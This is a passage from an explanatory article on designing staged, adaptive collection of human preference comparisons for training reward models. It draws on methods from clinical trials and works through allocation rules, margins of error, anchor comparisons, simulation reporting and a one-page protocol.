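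The weights clearly helped when Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to curved data. A line cannot fit every point, so oversampling unusual points pulls it away from the rest. But the weights made neural networks slightly worse at recognising handwritten digits, even though weighting gave a less biased and often less noisy estimate of the network's error. In other image experiments, the weights made little difference or slightly hurt performance.

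Farquhar and colleagues explain this by overfitting. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error underestimates its error on new data. Active selection favours hard examples, which pushes the training error up. In the digit experiment, the two biases were similar in size and partly cancelled out, so removing one left nothing to offset the other.

Reward models are large neural networks, which suggests that they can often do without the weights. But a reward model of any size gives each response a single score, so when raters disagree or preferences form a cycle, the mix of labels affects which compromise it learns. By this argument, the weights are most likely to help when the developer knows that the sample overrepresents raters or prompts whose labels conflict with the rest.

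Weights can make training noisier, because a few labels with large weights may dominate the fit. Weighting could also reduce the benefit of a rule that improves training by choosing unusual pairs, such as those with a large gap in quality.

Evaluation is different because overfitting does not distort the error measured on held-out data. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights when the test data were actively selected. A developer can therefore train one reward model with weights and another without, then test both on held-out comparisons that are either chosen at random or weighted to represent the prompts and raters that matter.

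## A staged collection plan worked through with numbers

Suppose a developer can afford 12,000 comparisons and wants to improve a policy on six kinds of prompt: factual questions, writing, coding, mathematics, medical questions and personal advice. The four-round plan below is an illustration, with sizes chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Round | Responses compared | Comparisons per category |
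|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting policy against a fixed reference model | 500 |
| 2 | Policy trained on round one, against the reference | 200, plus a share of 1,800 |
| 3 | Policy trained on rounds one and two, against the reference | 200, plus a share of 1,800 |
| 4 | Policy trained on rounds one to three, against the starting policy | 500 |

Round one gives each category's win rate a margin of error of about ±4.4 percentage points. In *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials*, Granholm, Jensen and colleagues (2025) call a first round like this a burn-in and recommend it to keep investigators from adapting to early chance results. In rounds two and three, 1,200 comparisons form a sampling floor that keeps every category in the data. Round four is confirmatory, and its 3,000 comparisons would give the overall win rate a margin of ±1.8 points, before any allowance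 for repeated labels from the same rater.

Each round also includes 300 anchor comparisons, 50 per category. The developer picks them at random from round one's material before any labels arrive, so they count as ordinary comparisons in that round. In later rounds they use up part of the budget, so the floor of 200 contains 150 fresh comparisons. Round four has 2,700 comparisons of the new policy with the old one, or 450 per category. That round's margins become ±1.9 points overall and ±4.6 points in each category.

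### A rule for the other 1,800 comparisons

After rounds one and two, a program subtracts each category's win rate from the average of the other five. If the largest gap exceeds six points, that category is flagged and receives 1,050 of the 1,800 comparisons, and the others receive 150 each. Otherwise, every category receives 300. With the floor of 200 per category included, a flagged category gets 1,250 comparisons and each of the others gets 350.

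The six-point threshold limits how often the rule reacts to chance. After round one, a gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If all six categories are equally strong, the rule flags one of them about 4% of the time. If one category truly trails the rest by five points, the rule flags it 34% of the time, and if it trails by ten, 95%. When nothing has been flagged, round two has only 450 new comparisons per category, so the chance of a false flag rises to about 6%. The chance of a false flag across both decisions is about 10%.

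The rule is fairly mild. An unflagged category keeps 70% of an equal share, which is close to the minimum in Granholm and colleagues' main example, where each of three treatments keeps at least 25% of the patients, or three-quarters of an equal share. Within each category, the developer draws prompts and responses at random, because Oh and colleagues found no consistent gain from choosing pairs actively when all candidates came from one model. A developer who mainly wanted an accurate reward model might instead use a rule like Zhao and Jun's within each category.

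### What 300 anchors can detect

If the developer treats the anchor labels from two rounds as independent samples, a change in the win rate has a margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{300}+\frac{0.25}{300}} \approx 8 \text{ points}.$$

A true shift of eight points would be statistically significant only about half the time. The shift would have to be about 11 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

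The developer can do better by comparing each anchor with itself. Some pairs have an obvious winner and others do not, and this variation adds noise when the two rounds are treated as separate samples. With pairing, an anchor that has the same winner both times contributes nothing to the change. Only those that switch matter, and if a fraction q of them switch, the margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{q}{300}}.$$

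In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their earlier choice 68% of the time, so q, the share that switched, was 32%. That would give a margin of 6.4 points, compared with 5.1 points if only 20% of anchors switched. Pairing doesn't narrow the margin on comparisons that raters split evenly, because half of those switch by chance. It also helps less when different people judge the anchors in each round, because two people disagree with each other more often than one person changes their own answer.

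### Simulating the plan before collection

A simulation shows how the plan would behave if the truth were known:

1. The developer chooses true win rates for the six categories, a rule for how they improve with training, and any drift or differences between raters.
2. A program draws round-one labels at random from those win rates and applies the six-point rule.
3. The program updates the true win rates to reflect training, then draws the next round.
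4. After round four, it records the results and starts again with new random labels.
5. The developer repeats the exercise with a uniform design, which gives every category 500 comparisons in every round.

The uniform design is the benchmark. Without it, the developer could mistake the ordinary benefit of more labels for a benefit of adapting.

The draft E20 guideline published by FDA lists eleven items for a simulation report. For this plan, the entries could be:

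| Item in the guideline | Entry for this plan |
|---|---|
| Key questions | Does the rule help a weak category? How often does it react to chance? |
| Designs and analyses | The four-round plan and the uniform benchmark |
| Quantities recorded | How often each category is flagged, final win rates, fewest labels in any category, and days of collection; for round four, Type I error, power, bias, squared error and interval coverage |
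| Existing knowledge | Learning curves, rater agreement and drift from earlier collections |
| Scenarios, with reasons | No difference; one category 5, 10 or 20 points behind; raters' standards shifting in one category or in all |
| Implementation | How the program generates labels and training gains; 100,000 runs for error rates and 10,000 for other quantities |
| Software | Commented code, an example command and the starting seed |
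| Summary of results | Both designs side by side in every scenario |
| Single simulated collections | One with a correct flag, one with a false flag and one with none |
| Limits | The effect of labels on the policy is an assumption |
| Whether the results answer the questions | A decision to keep, change or drop the rule |

*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris et al., 2017) gives a shorter checklist for any simulation: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands (the quantities to estimate), methods and performance measures.

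The table includes bias and interval coverage because researchers often leave them out. Song, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, reviewed 36 studies of trials and similar experiments. Among the studies where each measure was relevant, 26 of 32 calculated power, but only 8 of 35 calculated bias and 5 of 12 calculated interval coverage. A simulation that reports only power could make a rule look good even if the rule produces misleading win rates.

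The individual simulated collections are for people who will not read the averages. Pallmann and colleagues recommend walking a trial's committees and funders through individual simulated trials so they understand what each adaptation looks like in the data. An engineer who has seen a false flag in a simulation may be slower to believe a false flag in a real collection.

Granholm and colleagues advise simulating at least three scenarios, including one with no differences, one with small differences and one with large differences. The scenarios should cover a wide range because planning assumptions can be badly wrong. PANDA's *Adaptive design*, part of an online guide to adaptive trials, describes a trial of a rapid test for heart damage. The investigators expected to discharge 50% of patients successfully under routine care and hoped for 55% with the test. The actual figures were about 13%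 and 32%.

The 4% chance of a false flag when all six categories are equally strong assumes independent labels. Suppose instead that five specialists judge each category, each giving 100 labels, and that any two labels from the same specialist have a correlation of 0.05. The gaps then become 2.4 times as noisy, and the rule falsely flags a category about three-quarters of the time. The developer can prevent most of this by having every rater work on all six categories, because a rater who tends to favour the reference model then lowers all six win rates together and leaves the gaps unchanged.

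### A weak category, where adapting helps

Suppose the starting policy wins 35% of its comparisons on medical questions and 55% in every other category. Once a category has a few hundred training labels, n, suppose the policy's win rate against the reference is

$$65-\frac{400}{\sqrt n} \text{ for medical questions}, \qquad 65-\frac{100}{\sqrt n} \text{ for the others}.$$

Each category could therefore reach 65% with unlimited labels, but medical questions need 16 times as many to get equally close. The formula also assumes that labels in one category do not help in another.

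The 20-point gap in round one is far above the threshold, so the rule flags medical questions almost every time, and again after round two. If the developer keeps the anchors out of training, medical questions end with 2,850 training labels and each other category with 1,050. The uniform design gives every category 1,350.

| | Medical questions | Each other category | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
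| Starting policy | 35.0% | 55.0% | 51.7% |
| After three uniform rounds | 54.1% | 62.3% | 60.9% |
| After three rounds of the plan | 57.5% | 61.9% | 61.2% |

Adapting raises the score on medical questions by 3.4 points, lowers each of the other categories by 0.4 and raises the average by only 0.3. A better rule would not raise the average much more, because under these assumptions the average is highest when medical questions get about 2,700 labels, close to what the rule gave them. The reason to adapt is therefore that the weak category matters in itself, as medical questions may. If reward models transfer what they learn between categories, the gain is probably even smaller.

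The developer could not confirm the allocation rule's benefit from the collected data alone. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the new policy would beat the starting policy in 59.5% of round-four comparisons after the staged plan and in 59.3% after the uniform design. With a margin of error of ±1.9 points, round four can easily show that the new policy is better than the starting policy, but it cannot detect the 0.2-point difference between the two designs.

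### A change of instructions, where adapting misleads

Now suppose that all six categories follow the second formula and that the starting policy would normally win 55% of its comparisons in each. In rounds one and two, the developer instructs raters to penalise code that lacks tests, which lowers the policy's coding win rate by ten points. The developer drops that instruction before round three.

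| Recorded win rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.0% | 50.3% | 62.5% |
| Each other category | 55.0% | 60.3% | 61.3% |

The rule has about a 93% chance of flagging coding both times. The round-three policy is the first trained on the extra coding labels, and its recorded coding win rate is 12 points higher than in round two, while the others rose by one point. Training improved coding by about two points and the new instructions account for the other ten, but it looks as though the extra labels repaired a weakness. A uniform design would also have recorded a jump in coding, but without extra labels that could be credited for it.

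The anchors would probably not reveal the change. A ten-point shift in one category moves the average of all 300 anchors by only 1.7 points. The 50 coding anchors alone have a margin of error of about 20 points, or 16 if the comparison is paired and 32% of the anchors switch.

Round four limits the damage because the same raters judge both policies under the same instructions. The recorded rise from 45% to 62.5% would imply that the new policy beats the old one on coding about two-thirds of the time. Round four would instead show a figure of about 58%, close to the 57% in other categories. The misdirected labels lower the average final win rate by less than 0.2 points if the coding labels collected under the old instructions are as useful for training as any others. The harm could be larger if those labels train the reward model to favor tests that users do not want.

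The safeguard suggested earlier, giving new instructions to a random half of the raters, would reveal the change. Round three's 1,200 fresh coding comparisons would split into two groups of 600, and the ten-point difference between them would exceed the margin of error of about 5.7 points, though that margin would be somewhat wider if raters differ.

### The protocol on one page

With that safeguard added, the developer can write the plan down and date it before round one.

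| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Arms | Six prompt categories that count equally. Each has a fresh pool of 10,000 prompts in every round. |
| Comparisons | Rounds one to three compare the current policy with the reference model. Round four compares the new policy with the starting policy. Raters do not see model names and must choose a winner. |
| Allocation rule | Round one: 500 per category. Rounds two and three: 200 per category, then 1,800 by the six-point rule, using only the latest round's fresh labels. Round four: 500 per category. Every total includes 50 anchors per category. |
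| Raters | Every rater judges the same mix of categories as the round as a whole. |
| Logged before each label | Sampling probability, round, category, model versions, rater code and instruction version. |
| Permitted deviations | In rounds two and three, a named colleague who does not train the model may move up to 300 of the 1,800 comparisons to investigate dangerous answers. New instructions go to a random half of raters for one round. The log gives the date, the reason and who had seen the win rates. Round four allows no changes, but the developer stops and restarts it if a dangerous failure appears. |
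| Primary analysis | The average of the six round-four win rates, with a 95% interval that allows for repeated labels from the same rater. The developer calculates it once, after the last label. |
| Training data | Fresh labels from rounds one to three enter training when their round closes. Anchor labels never do. Round-four labels may enter only after the primary analysis is final. |

In round two, a prompt's chance of selection is 12% in a flagged category (1,200 fresh comparisons from 10,000 prompts) and 3% in any other category. An analysis that weights the categories equally therefore gives each label from a flagged category a quarter of the weight of a label from any other category. If the colleague moves comparisons, the log has to record the new probabilities before the draw.

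If labels are independent, 2,700 comparisons give the primary analysis an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 52.7%. The results for the six separate categories are less certain. To keep the chance of finding a false difference in any of them near 5%, the developer would need a margin of ±6.2 points for each category instead of ±4.6.

The developer should also run the same standard tests on the old and new policies, because Oh and colleagues found that a policy can win more comparisons while losing accuracy.

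In its draft, FDA also asks whether a trial's conduct changed noticeably after an interim analysis, so the round-by-round report of raters and prompts should include how long each comparison took. The reporting standard for adaptive trials, as quoted by Robertson and colleagues, encourages investigators who used simulations to help justify their design to share the simulation protocol and cite the code.

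### One large round or continuous updating

A developer could instead collect 9,000 comparisons in one uniform round, train once and keep the 3,000 for confirmation. Each category would have 1,500 labels, which would narrow the margin on its first win rate from ±4.4 points to ±2.5. If the collection were short, it would need no anchors. But all the training labels would describe the starting policy's responses, which is an inefficient use of expensive feedback according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025).

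One large round is better when the models are finished, when training will change the policy only slightly, or when raters work much faster than the developer can retrain. Granholm and colleagues cite a suggestion that adaptive trials are worthwhile only if follow-up takes less than a quarter of the recruitment period. By analogy, if raters need 30 days for 12,000 comparisons and each update takes three days, the ratio of update time to rating time is 0.1 and multiple rounds are practical. If raters need only six days, the ratio is 0.5, and the small gains from adapting probably don't justify the wait.

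At the other extreme, the developer could update after every 64 labels, making about 140 updates before the confirmatory round. Each batch would contain about 11 comparisons per category, far too few for the six-point rule. Combining 47 batches would bring the number back to 500 per category, but the win rates would mix results from 47 different policies. It would be much harder to find a weak category or a change in the raters.

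Continuous updating may still produce the better policy. Asghari and colleagues found a tenfold saving with simulated raters. If even part of that saving comes from frequent updates and holds with people, frequent updates would matter far more than the 0.3 points gained by moving labels between categories. They make most sense when retraining is quick and stable, and the developer cares more about the final policy than about what improved it.

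The developer can also combine the two. In rounds two and three, the developer could keep the category totals fixed while updating the policy within each round, as long as the log records which version wrote each response. Before round four, the developer would freeze the policy and measure it exactly as planned.
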